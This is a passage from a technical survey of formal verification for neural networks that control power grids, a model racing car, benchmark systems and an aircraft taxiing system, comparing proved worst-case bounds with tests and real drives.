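| 162 buses | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

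On the 118-bus grid, the worst line overload was 33 times the largest found in 100,000 examples. On the 57-bus grid, the solver found that no permitted demands overload any line. In the other cases, it also returned the demands that cause the worst violation, so an engineer can run the network on them and confirm the violation.

These results are slightly weaker than the "exact" guarantees that Venzke and colleagues describe. To save time, they fixed 56.5% of the ReLUs as always active or always inactive because those ReLUs had never changed state on the data. An untested combination of demands could switch one of them, and the solver would not account for it, so the true worst case could be higher than the table shows.

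The worst cases all lay at the edges of the permitted range of demands. For three of the grids, Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range from 60–100% to 68–92% without retraining, and every worst-case figure fell below 20% of its original value. An operator can therefore get a better guarantee by training a network on a wider range of demands than it will be used for.

Some questions are hard to answer even when the physics is linear. Venzke and colleagues also asked how far the network's settings could be from the true optimum, which puts a second optimisation problem inside the first. They replaced the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Under these conditions, either the grid is exactly at a given limit or that limit has no effect on the cost, and each such either-or needs another binary variable. Solving the resulting problem took 25.6 minutes on average for the 118-bus grid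 and did not finish within three hours for the 162-bus and 300-bus grids.

### Alternating current adds products of unknowns

In a real grid the magnitude of the voltage varies as well as its angle. Engineers describe the voltage at each bus by two numbers, a real part a and an imaginary part b. For a line without resistance, the power flow becomes

P = (b₁a₂ − a₁b₂)/x

This formula multiplies two unknowns, so adding it to the query turns the mixed-integer linear program into a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. Such programs are much harder to solve because, while a ReLU becomes linear after one split, a product of two continuous quantities stays nonlinear however many times the solver splits their ranges.

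Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis ran into this problem in early work on alternating-current grids, when they tried to find the worst line overload that a neural network could cause on a 39-bus grid. After five hours, the solver had not closed the gap between its upper bound and the best solution it had found. Venzke and colleagues had answered the same question for a 39-bus grid in minutes using the linear model.

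Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, responded with a method called Sequential Targeted Tightening. It does not solve the quadratic program exactly. It computes an upper bound and then improves it in steps:

1. Replace every product xᵢxⱼ with a new variable Xᵢⱼ, including products of the binary variables for the ReLUs. The problem is now linear in the new variables.
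2. Require the matrix of new variables to be positive semidefinite, which is the matrix equivalent of a number being zero or more. This keeps part of the connection between X and x, and the problem stays convex, so a solver can find its maximum without splitting into cases.
3. Multiply pairs of known inequalities together to get new ones, called Sherali-Adams cuts.
4. Add the few cuts that the current solution violates most, solve again, and repeat.

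An example with one variable shows why the cuts matter. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the goal is to maximize x² − x, whose maximum is 0. With X standing for x², step 2 requires only that X ≥ x², so X − x has no upper bound. But x and 1 − x are both at least 0, so their product x − x² is too. Replacing x² with X gives the cut X ≤ x, which limits X − x to at most 0, the true maximum.

Using every cut would be too slow. The query for one line in a 14-bus grid has 398 linear inequalities and therefore 398², or 158,404, possible cuts. In that example, adding the worst 8 cuts in each of four rounds made about 2,500 others hold as well. Every round gives a valid upper bound, so the method is sound whenever it stops.

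Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis compared their method with the commercial solver Gurobi, giving both the same amount of time. On the largest grid, with 200 buses, Gurobi's bounds on errors in active power were on average 949 times looser. On grids of 14 to 118 buses, they were on average 2 to 10 times looser, though Gurobi's bound was tighter in some queries. For a voltage error whose quadratic terms were convex, Gurobi found the exact answer almost 100 times faster.

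This work made progress on the mathematical problem behind the 39-bus failure, but Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis did not rerun that case. They tested networks that approximate the power flow equations, with one hidden layer of 25 to 100 ReLUs, and only outlined how to extend the method to optimal power flow. They did not assess whether the bounds were small enough to be useful. The 200-bus queries took about 40 minutes each, and the solver ran into numerical problems in several tests.

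### The choice of outputs decides what can be checked

Part of the difficulty comes from what the network outputs, which the designer chooses. Giraud and colleagues compared two designs on the same grids in a study first released in October 2025 and since revised.

The first, the power network, outputs the settings an operator controls, namely the active power and voltage magnitude of each generator. A conventional power flow solver then has to find the voltages at other buses and the currents in the lines by correcting a guess until the equations balance, and bound propagation cannot handle that loop. So a verifier can check the generator settings but not the line flows. The alternative, putting the power flow equations into the query as constraints, failed on the 39-bus grid.

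The second, the voltage network, outputs the real and imaginary voltage at every bus, which together determine everything else about the grid. Let vᵣ and vᵢ be the two parts of the voltage at a bus and iᵣ and iᵢ the two parts of the current entering the grid there. Multiplying all the voltages by a fixed matrix Y, which describes the lines, gives all the currents. The active power p and the reactive power q (the part that flows back and forth without delivering energy) are then

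p = vᵣiᵣ + vᵢiᵢ,  q = vᵢiᵣ − vᵣiᵢ

The generator's output is p plus the local demand. The equations still contain products, but these are now part of a fixed chain of calculations from the neural network's output to each limit. A verifier can follow this chain to check every constraint. Most constraints also involve only a few buses, so the verifier can ignore the parts of the neural network that compute the other voltages.

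The voltages from the voltage network correspond to slightly different demands from those it received, whereas the power network's solver balances supply and demand exactly. For the 793-bus grid, the version trained for verification matched total active demand to 98.7%, but individual loads only to 84.9%, and to 72.0% for reactive power. A proof about line flows therefore covers only the grid state that the network outputs. If an operator set the generators to match that state and customers drew their actual demands, the grid would settle into a somewhat different one.

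### Training against the bound

Checking a finished network often gives bounds too loose to use, so researchers have tried to use verification during training. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) added penalties for breaking the optimality conditions of the linear model and found that worst-case violations fell. They also searched for the worst input and added it, with its correct solution, to the training data. A later version ran a mixed-integer program at every training step, which was too slow for large networks.

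Giraud and colleagues use bound propagation instead, because it is fast and because its bounds change smoothly enough with the weights for gradient descent to reduce them. The ordinary loss measures errors and broken limits on the training examples. The new loss adds a term for inputs that are not among the examples:

loss = ordinary loss + Λ · (sum, over the types of limit, of the average upper bound on the violation)

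Λ sets the weight given to the bounds. Each bound covers every permitted combination of demands, so reducing it also limits violations that don't appear in any example.

Bound propagation needs straight-line limits for the nonlinear steps. For the magnitude of a voltage or current with parts a and b, the training method uses

√(a² + b²) ≤ max(|a|, |b|) + 0.414·min(|a|, |b|)

which is at most about 8% too high. With a = 3 and b = 4 it gives 5.24 instead of 5. For a product of two quantities it uses four linear inequalities known as a McCormick relaxation, whose looseness depends on how widely the two quantities range. If both lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and both happen to equal 1, the relaxation allows a product between 0.99 and 1.01. If both lie between 0 and 2, it allows anything from 0 to 2.

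Training therefore adds the bounds in stages. For the first 50 passes through the data, the network learns only from the ordinary loss. Training then adds the bounds on voltages and currents, and after pass 300 it adds the bounds on generator power. By then the voltages and currents have narrower ranges, so the relaxations of their products are tighter. Halfway through the 1,000 passes, the method sets half of the weights to zero, which tightens the bounds further. For the 793-bus voltage network, training with bounds took 28.3 hours, compared with 19.9 hours without them.

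After training, α,β-CROWN checks the result using the original nonlinear equations. It can only check whether a violation stays below a given threshold, so Giraud and colleagues search for the lowest threshold it can prove. For example, if the search starts with a range of 0 to 8 and the verifier proves that the violation is at most 4, the upper end becomes 4. If the verifier then times out on a threshold of 2, the lower end becomes 2 and the search tries 3, even though the timeout doesn't prove that a violation of 2 exists. They report the upper end, which is always a proved bound. The search had 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

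The table gives the results for active generator power in the voltage networks. Engineers express power "per unit", as a multiple of a reference value. "Tested" is the worst violation among 5,000 test examples, and "proved" is the upper bound from the verifier.

| Grid | Ordinary training: tested | Ordinary training: proved | Training with bounds: tested | Training with bounds: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
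| 57 buses | 0.10 | 68.89 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 118 buses | 1.21 | 70.98 | 1.48 | 2.32 |
| 300 buses | 3.80 | 171.85 | 3.70 | 17.20 |
| 793 buses | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |

On the 793-bus grid, the bound on voltage violations also fell from 53.0 to 0.35 per unit, and the bound on line flows fell from 38.33 to 2.12. On the 57-bus grid, the verifier proved that the neural network trained with bounds never overloads a line.

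### What a bound of 3,820 means

The reference value in test grids of this kind is usually 100 megawatts, which would make 3,820 per unit equal to 382,000 megawatts, about 29 times the nominal load of the 793-bus grid. This is the smallest bound the verifier could prove in 300 seconds, and it does not show that any demands cause a violation that large. The true worst case for that network lies between 0.75, which testing found, and 3,820.

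The bound of 1.0 in the two-ReLU example was similarly loose because it combined values that cannot occur together, and this can happen in many more ways in a grid. Giraud and colleagues give the example of a line with a reactance of 0.0002 per unit, where the current is 5,000 times the voltage difference between the line's ends. An error of 0.01 in a voltage therefore becomes an error of 50 in the current. They raise this as a problem for training, but it can also loosen a bound. If two neighbouring voltages always rise and fall together but the relaxation lets them differ by 0.01, the verifier has to allow for a current of 50 that never flows. The relaxation of the power equations then multiplies this range by the range of the voltage.

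A loose bound is also not evidence that the network is safe. In the linear case, the worst generator violation was up to 7.7 times the worst in the data, so the figure of 0.75 from testing is probably too low. If the ratio were similar here, the true worst violation would be a few units, far below 3,820 but still serious.

Training with bounds clearly improved what the verifier could prove, but it may not have improved the network's behaviour, since the worst violation in testing got slightly larger on three of the four grids. The published figures don't show whether the old network had rare, severe failures that the new one lacks or was just harder to analyse.

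The remaining bounds are too large to certify the network, which would require proving that the violation is zero. For generator power this is impossible, because testing had already found a violation of 0.76 on the 793-bus grid. For voltage, the proved bound is 0.35 per unit, and the worst violation found in testing is 0.05. Grids normally keep voltages within 5% to 10% of their nominal value, so an excess of 0.35 per unit would be several times the permitted deviation. Giraud and colleagues say that they verified all operational constraints, but they mean that they computed a bound for each constraint, not that they proved each one holds.

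They argue that the generator violations matter less, because an operator can cut each setting back to its limit. But this changes the power entering the grid, which in turn changes the voltages and line flows. The bounds on those quantities apply to the original settings.

More computing time would tighten some of the bounds. Shrinking the range of demands cut the power networks' remaining violations to at most 5% of their original values. For the voltage networks, the bounds stayed large even when the range was very small, which Giraud and colleagues attribute to the nonlinear steps between the voltages and the limits. So the design that makes every constraint checkable also makes the bounds looser. Giraud and colleagues plan to look for guaranteed limits on the power flow solver's result, which would let them verify line flows for the power networks as well.

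### The North Sea Wind Power Hub: a simulator that does not fit into a proof

The power flow equations are at least short enough to write into a query. This was impractical for the system that Stiasny, Chevalier and colleagues (2022) studied in *Closing the Loop: A Framework for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Power Systems*. The system was the North Sea Wind Power Hub, a proposed offshore grid. In their model, it connects five wind farms, a rotating machine that stabilises the voltage, and two converters that send the power ashore as direct current. Differential equations describe how 164 quantities in the model change over time.

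The operator chooses four numbers: the active and reactive power of the turbines, and two settings that control how strongly they respond to changes in frequency and voltage. The question is whether oscillations in the hub die out fast enough. Engineers measure this with the damping ratio. If an oscillation decays at a rate −σ and has an angular frequency ω, then

damping ratio = −σ/√(σ² + ω²)

For σ = −4.4 and ω = 65.8, the damping ratio is about 6.7%. The requirement was at least 3%, which means each swing is at least about 17% smaller than the one before. This had to hold for every oscillation below 500 Hz, even if any one turbine failed.

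To compute the lowest damping ratio for one choice of the four numbers, the simulator solves the power flow equations, sets all 164 quantities to their steady values, and approximates the differential equations by linear ones around that state. It then finds the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix, which give σ and ω for each oscillation, and takes the lowest ratio. It repeats these steps for the loss of each turbine.

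A computer can do this for any particular setting. A verifier would have to cover all settings at once, and the eigenvalues depend on a large matrix whose entries depend on the solution of a set of nonlinear equations. In principle one could write these conditions as equations with products of unknowns, but a solver that has difficulty with the power flow of 39 buses is very unlikely to solve them. Stiasny and colleagues judged the calculation too intractable for worst-case guarantees.

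They trained a ReLU network to predict the damping ratio from the four numbers and verified only the network. The permitted values of these numbers form a four-dimensional box with 16 corners. From a corner where the network predicts a stable hub, a mixed-integer linear program finds the nearest point where the predicted damping ratio drops to the 3% threshold plus a small margin. This proves that the network predicts stability at every point closer to that corner. The same method works from corners where the network predicts instability.

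They then used these regions to choose new training data. Sampling where the network never predicts a value near the threshold seemed less useful, so they drew 200 new settings from outside the regions, ran the simulator on them, and continued training. This helped only modestly, because the proved regions covered just 40% or so of the box. Two simpler methods targeted settings near the threshold directly. One ran the network on a million random settings and kept those with predictions near 3%. The other used the simulator to move step by step from a known setting towards the threshold.

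The table shows results for networks that started with 625 simulated settings on a regular grid. The error is the average over 100 training runs, measured on test settings with a true damping ratio between 2.75% and 3.25%.

| Added training data | Share of added settings within 0.25 points of the 3% threshold | Mean squared error near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.63 |
| 200 settings chosen by verification | 1.2% | 1.47 |
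| 200 settings chosen by the network's predictions | 8.6% | 1.28 |
| 202 settings found by moving towards the threshold | 76.7% | 0.68 |

When the initial 625 settings came from Latin hypercube sampling instead, the verification-based choice did not reduce the error near the threshold. Stiasny and colleagues saw more promise in other uses of verification, such as finding inputs where a small change alters the prediction sharply and mapping regions of settings where the network's prediction is certain. Mapping these regions by sampling is unreliable. In one run, the estimated size of a region changed abruptly at about the 1,100th sample, and another run needed several hundred thousand samples to reach the same accuracy.

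They lost the guarantee about the hub. At settings x, the simulator gives a damping ratio s(x) and the network predicts n(x). If someone could prove that the two never differ by more than e, then a proof that n(x) is at least 3% + e would also prove that s(x) is at least 3%. Sequential Targeted Tightening computes this kind of e for the power flow equations, because they can go into the query. For the hub, the difference between s and n is known only at settings that someone has simulated. A region where the network provably predicts stability may therefore contain settings at which the simulated hub is unstable.

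Even with such an e, the proof would apply only to the simulator. The hub did not exist, so nobody could compare the model with measurements. The linear approximation also holds only for small disturbances, and the study left out several higher-frequency oscillations that were closer to instability.

### Looking for the worst case from below

Some researchers have given up the upper bound to work at a larger scale. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that decide which power lines to switch off when there is a risk of wildfire. Switching off a line prevents it from starting a fire but can also cut power to customers, which engineers call load shedding. A conventional solver takes more than 15 hours to find the best choice of lines for a 118-bus grid, which is too slow for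 next-day decisions. The largest neural network had 9.64 million parameters, although the paper's abstract gives the figure as more than 10 million.

The question was how much load the network's decisions could force the operator to shed. Chevalier and colleagues set this up as a contest between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses the demands, within 25% of their normal values, along with the fire risk of each line and the weight given to that risk. The network then decides which lines to switch off, and the defender adjusts the generators to keep as many customers supplied as possible:

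worst case = max over the attacker's choices of (min over the defender's choices of load shed)

They simplified the defender's problem in two steps. First they relaxed the power flow equations to make the problem convex. A relaxation gives the defender options that do not exist in reality, so it can only underestimate the load shed. Then they replaced the minimisation with its dual, an equivalent maximisation, which left a single maximisation to solve. A standard solver searched for a good solution by following gradients, and a graphics processor computed the network's gradients. This avoids encoding the network, which is why its size matters so little. The search took about 1 to 31 seconds.

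Such a search may miss the worst case, so its result is only a lower bound on how bad things can get, whereas a safety proof needs an upper bound. Chevalier and colleagues compared their results with the worst of 100 random inputs for each of 12 networks on three grids. They rounded the networks' outputs to on-off decisions and solved the full alternating-current equations. The inputs found by their search led to between 1.15 and 3.6 times as much load shedding as the worst random inputs. The convex relaxation with the same lines switched off gave almost identical amounts. Since the relaxation can only underestimate the load shedding required, no better adjustment of the generators would have avoided these losses.

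The same kind of search could help interpret the bounds of Giraud and colleagues. On the 793-bus grid, it might find a violation well above 0.76 per unit, which would show that actual violations account for part of the remaining bound of 4.66. The switching networks still lack an upper bound, which Chevalier and colleagues plan to obtain by adding relaxations of the network itself.

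## A racing car steered from laser scans: proofs compared with real drives

A network that steers a car works in a closed loop, so a proof has to follow the car through time, whereas a network that runs a power grid makes one decision for each set of demands. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, attempted such proofs for a small racing car and then drove the real car with the same networks. Two of the networks they had proved safe crashed in 18 of 20 drives down an ordinary hallway.

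### The car and its scanner

The F1/10 is a model car built for autonomous racing competitions. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but in this study it ran at constant throttle with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The network controlled only the steering. The track was a square of hallways.

Four quantities describe the car: its position (x, y), its speed v and its heading θ. If δ is the steering angle and a prime marks a rate of change, then

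x′ = v·cos θ,  y′ = v·sin θ

v′ = 1.633·(2.4 − v),  θ′ = v·tan δ / 0.45

Ivanov and colleagues fitted the constants to the real car. They left out sideways slip because most tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula. They found that omitting it made no significant difference at low speed.

The car's only sensor was a LiDAR, a scanner that sends out 1,081 laser rays across 270 degrees and measures the distance to the first obstacle along each. If a ray meets nothing within 5 metres, the reading is 5 metres. For a wall at distance d, and a ray at an angle φ to the shortest line to that wall, the model gives

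reading = d / cos φ

This formula is very sensitive to the car's heading for rays almost parallel to a wall. With the wall 1 metre away, turning the car by one degree changes a reading at φ = 0 by less than a millimetre, but a reading at φ = 75° by 27 centimetres.

The scanner model also has to determine which wall each ray hits. In a turn, a ray could hit any of four walls, so the formula has four cases. If the car's position is even slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and a verifier has to consider both cases.

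### Sixteen controllers and one property

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and training strengthens those that earn more reward. They gave 10 points for each time step without a crash and subtracted 100 for a crash. They also gave a small penalty for sharp steering on straight stretches, because smooth controllers are easier to verify. They used two training algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3.

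Every network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons with tanh activations. Twelve used only 21 of the scanner's rays, with three networks for each combination of algorithm and size. Four more used 41 or 61 rays.

The property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall for 7 seconds, which is long enough to take one turn. The network chose a new steering angle ten times a second, so the proof had to cover 70 decisions in a row.

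### Computing a reachable set

The reachable set contains every state the car can get to from the permitted starting states. A verifier computes it one time step at a time:

1. Take a set that contains every state the car could be in now.
2. Work out the range of each laser reading from those states.
3. Work out the range of steering angles the network could give for those readings.
4. Use the equations of motion to find a set containing every state the car could be in a tenth of a second later.
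5. Check that this set stays clear of the walls, then repeat from step 1.

The exact set soon has a complicated shape, so the verifier encloses it in a simpler one. Like a relaxation, the simpler set includes some states that the car can't reach. The verifier starts the next step from this larger set and encloses the result again, which adds more unreachable states. This buildup of extra states is called the wrapping effect.

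A small example shows how fast it can be. Take two quantities p and q, each between −1 and 1, and suppose that every time step rotates the point (p, q) by 45 degrees:

new p = (p − q)/√2,  new q = (p + q)/√2

Rotation does not change size, so the true set is always a square with sides of length 2. After one step the square stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it runs from −1.41 to 1.41 in both directions. That box includes the point (1.41, 1.41), which no starting point reaches. The second step rotates the whole box, and the new enclosure runs from −2 to 2. By then the true square has turned 90 degrees and fits between −1 and 1 again.

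| Steps | True range of p | Range according to the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.41 | ±1.41 |
| 2 | ±1 | ±2 |
| 8 | ±1 | ±16 |
| 20 | ±1 | ±1,024 |

One remedy is to use shapes that can tilt and bend. Flow*, the program that did most of the computing for the racing car, describes the set by polynomials in the starting state plus a small error interval. Polynomials can represent the rotation above exactly but can only approximate cosines and tanh functions, so the error interval still grows for the car.

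The other remedy is to start from a smaller set. In the example, a starting box a fifth as wide leads to a final box a fifth as wide. Ivanov and colleagues cut the 20-centimetre strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and verified each piece separately. Where verification failed, they tried pieces 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres wide.

Fink, Adiego and colleagues point out in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* that the physical equations and any signal processing must fit the way a verification tool represents sets. Ivanov and colleagues could encode the scanner model in only one tool, Verisig, which rewrites a tanh network as a system of differential equations so that Flow* can analyze the network in the same way as the car.

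### How many rays the verifier could handle

The table shows how far the proofs got. Times are averages for one piece of the starting strip.

| Training and neurons per layer | Rays | Controllers proved safe | Width of pieces | Time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG, 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| TD3, 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
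| TD3, 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 cm | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| TD3, 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 0.2 cm | 3.3 hours |
| TD3, 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
| TD3, 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

A complete proof needed 40 or 100 pieces, which could run in parallel on an 80-core machine. For a controller with 21 rays, a proof took between 42 and 115 hours of processor time in total. The 41-ray controller took about 13 days of processor time, and two of its pieces had not finished after 24 hours each. Ivanov and colleagues put the limit at around 40 rays, compared with 1,081 on the real scanner. That estimate is slightly generous, because the 41-ray proof is missing two pieces.

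The network accounted for only about 10% of the verification time. Most of the rest went to modeling the car and especially the scanner, because the number of ways the rays can hit different walls grows exponentially with the number of rays. The size of a network affected verification less than its smoothness did. Two of the larger TD3 networks were faster to verify than most of the smaller ones, but none of the larger DDPG networks could be verified.

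### The same controllers in a real hallway

The real hallway had the same dimensions as the modelled one, but it had reflective surfaces. When such a surface deflects a ray, the scanner reports no obstacle in that direction, even if there is a wall. In the scanner model, every ray gives the distance to the wall it hits, so the proofs did not cover these readings.

Ivanov and colleagues tested each of the twelve 21-ray controllers in ten drives with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unchanged. They counted a 7-second drive as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre margin in the proofs.

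| Controller | Proved safe | Safe drives, reflections covered | Safe drives, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, first | yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, second | yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, third | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, first | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, second | no | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, third | no | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
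| Five TD3 controllers | yes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| One TD3 controller | no | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With the reflective surfaces covered, the seven verified controllers were safe in 91% of drives and the other five in 90%. Ivanov and colleagues describe the verification result as strongly correlated with safe driving. If they mean that verification picked out the safer controllers, these figures don't support the claim. The figures do support the claim that the scanner model was fairly accurate once most reflections were gone. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to scanner faults that they could not eliminate.

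In the unchanged hallway, safety depended far more on the training algorithm than on whether a controller had been verified. The TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 drives and the DDPG controllers in 22 of 60. The two verified DDPG controllers did worse than two unverified ones. Verifying those two had required finer pieces than verifying the TD3 controllers, which suggests that their steering was more sensitive to small changes in the readings. But the need for finer pieces would not have reliably predicted unsafe drives, because two controllers that failed verification even with the finest pieces were safe in 8 drives out of 10.

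To check that missing rays could cause such crashes, Ivanov and colleagues went back to the simulator and removed five rays at random around the turn. The first DDPG controller in the table was then safe in only 24% of simulated drives, and a larger DDPG controller in 51%. Two TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. The simulator could therefore reproduce the fault quite well once the researchers knew to include it, but they could not train a controller that coped with it.

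### A faster verifier would not have prevented the crashes

The unfinished proofs for 61 rays and the crashes of verified controllers are separate problems. A verifier fast enough for all 1,081 rays, with the same scanner formula, would have proved the car safe in a hallway without reflections, but the real car would still have driven into the wall.

Correcting the scanner model makes the verification problem even larger. If any five of 21 rays can fail, there are 20,349 combinations to consider at every time step. The corrected property would also be false for the four controllers tested in simulation, since the simulated crashes are counterexamples. Finding this out would still have been better than getting a proof, because it would have shown the danger before anyone drove the car. A laser scanner at least has a formula that can be corrected, while a camera has none.

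### Closed-loop verification in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The table gives some results for three of them.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
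|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance for 5 seconds | proved, 3 s | proved, 3 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | proved, 33 s | proved, 58 min | unknown |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | not proved |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, robust training | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 8 s |
| Spacecraft docks within speed limits | unknown | no result | unknown |

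These times are much shorter than those Verisig needed for the racing car, but the problems are simpler. The controllers have at most 12 inputs and about a thousand neurons, and none steers from a laser scan. The results are essentially the same as in 2025, apart from some faster running times.

Proofs still often fail because the enclosure grows. On the docking benchmark, simulated spacecraft appear stable while CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove docking safe only with half the range of starting speeds, and could verify the quadrotor only from a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction. In another benchmark, a controller must balance a pole on a cart, with a new command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA verified this from a starting region 40% as wide as the one specified, and Sasaki and colleagues suspect that such frequent control steps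 make the bounds too loose.

All of these benchmarks define the physical system by equations, so the competition can't show whether the equations are right, but it does show how much the results depend on them. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into a target range in time, while the fourth, immrax, found a violation. immrax modeled the controller as adjusting its output continuously, whereas the others modeled it as acting every 0.05 seconds. Both results can be correct because they describe different systems.

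The proofs in the competition also cover only short periods, from less than a second to 40 seconds. Daggitt and colleagues note that the performance of such tools declines rapidly as the period gets longer. To cover unlimited time, people usually look for an invariant, a condition that stays true at every later step once it is true. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses an invariant to prove that a car in a single motorway lane never collides with the cars ahead or behind, even if its reaction time and braking force vary. The work also revealed that the written specification of the case study disagreed with the simulator that came with it. A proof can expose such a mismatch because both descriptions are available to compare, but it could not expose the hallway reflections, which were missing from both the racing car's specification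 and its simulator.

### Networks trained to be easy to enclose

Training can make a controller faster to verify. The robot benchmark in the table has two controllers of the same size for the same task, and CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, build the ease of enclosure into the network. Their network is a difference, f = G − H, of two smaller networks whose outputs never fall when an input rises. For inputs between a low corner and a high corner, this gives

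G(low) − H(high) ≤ f ≤ G(high) − H(low)

A verifier only has to run the two networks at the two corners. The bounds are tighter or looser depending on how the function is divided between G and H. In one of the paper's examples, f(x) = 1 − |x − 1| has a true range of 0 to 1 for x between 0 and 2. With G = x and H = 2·max(0, x − 1), the bounds are −2 and 2. With G = min(x, 1) and H = max(0, x − 1), they are −1 and 1. Training adds the width of the bounds to the loss, which pushes the network towards divisions that give tighter bounds. On one test function with eight-layer networks, this method was 256 times faster than CROWN and gave tighter bounds. α-CROWN's bounds were about 5% tighter still but took 20,600 times as long.

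Fingerhut and colleagues also predicted the state of a system of tanks by applying a network repeatedly, using each box as the input to the next step. The boxes stayed close to the true reachable set, while an established method applied to an ordinary eight-layer network diverged. But boxes suit the tanks well because, with a constant input, a higher starting state always leads to a higher later state. In the rotation example, p falls when q rises, so passing a box from step to step would widen the bounds to ±1.41, then ±2, and so on, however tightly the network itself was enclosed.

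The bounds also apply only to the network's predictions, not to the real tanks, as Fingerhut and colleagues acknowledge. Better training can therefore ease the problem of scale, but it does not correct a wrong model of the physical system.

### Checking the model while the system runs

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a verified model into a runtime monitor, a simple checker that compares the system with the model during operation and switches to a safe fallback action when they don't match. The system is provably safe as long as the monitor's conditions hold.

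Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The water level is x, the maximum is m, and the controller sets the flow f at least once every ε seconds. The model permits any flow with

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If m = 10, x = 9.5 and ε = 1, the highest permitted inflow is 0.5 per second. If a controller commands an inflow of 0.8, the monitor blocks the command before the valve moves. This works even if the controller is a neural network, because the monitor checks only the command. A second check compares the next measurement with the model. After one second at an inflow of 0.3, the level should be 9.8. If it is 9.9, water is entering from a source the model does not include.

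The monitor can stop a bad command before it takes effect, but it can detect a wrong model only from what has already happened, so the fallback might come too late. Mitsch and Platzer therefore need a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model, and without one they can offer only a best effort. The monitor's conditions also assume exact arithmetic, which no processor can carry out in practice. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that converts the conditions into machine code with a proof that the conversion preserves safety.

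Sensors add another difficulty, because a monitor has only their measurements to work with. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to sensors with a known maximum error. A reflected laser ray doesn't fit this assumption well. If a wall is 1 metre away and the reading is 5 metres, the error is 4 metres, and a monitor that tolerated errors that large could hardly locate the car in the hallway.

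Comparing successive readings would catch some of these faults. The racing car moves at most 24 centimetres between scans, so a ray pointing straight at a wall can't jump from 1 metre to 5. But a surface that reflects from the start of a drive causes no jump, and near a corner a ray can pass the edge of one wall and correctly measure another much farther away. The missing rays that Ivanov and colleagues reproduced in simulation were around the turn, where faults would be hardest to distinguish from normal readings this way.

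## An aircraft taxiing by camera: no equation for the picture

Boeing developed the neural network TaxiNet for an experimental system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The system uses a camera instead of a laser scanner like the racing car's. From one picture, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A simple controller then steers towards the centre. The main requirement is that the aircraft never leaves the paved surface.

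Researchers use the name for several networks. Boeing's has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Other groups trained much smaller networks on grey images of 27 × 54 or 8 × 16 pixels, and these networks are easier to verify.

### The missing step in the loop

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the aircraft by its offset p from the centre line and its heading error θ. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz of Reluplex.) The taxi speed v is 5 metres per second, the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, and Δt is the time step. If φ is the steering angle, then

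next p = p + v·Δt·sin θ

next θ = θ + (v/L)·Δt·tan φ

The controller computes φ from the network's estimates of p and θ, with angles in degrees:

φ = −0.74·(estimated p) − 0.44·(estimated θ)

If the aircraft is 5 metres off centre, points straight ahead and gets correct estimates, the steering angle is −3.7 degrees, which turns it back at about 3.7 degrees per second.

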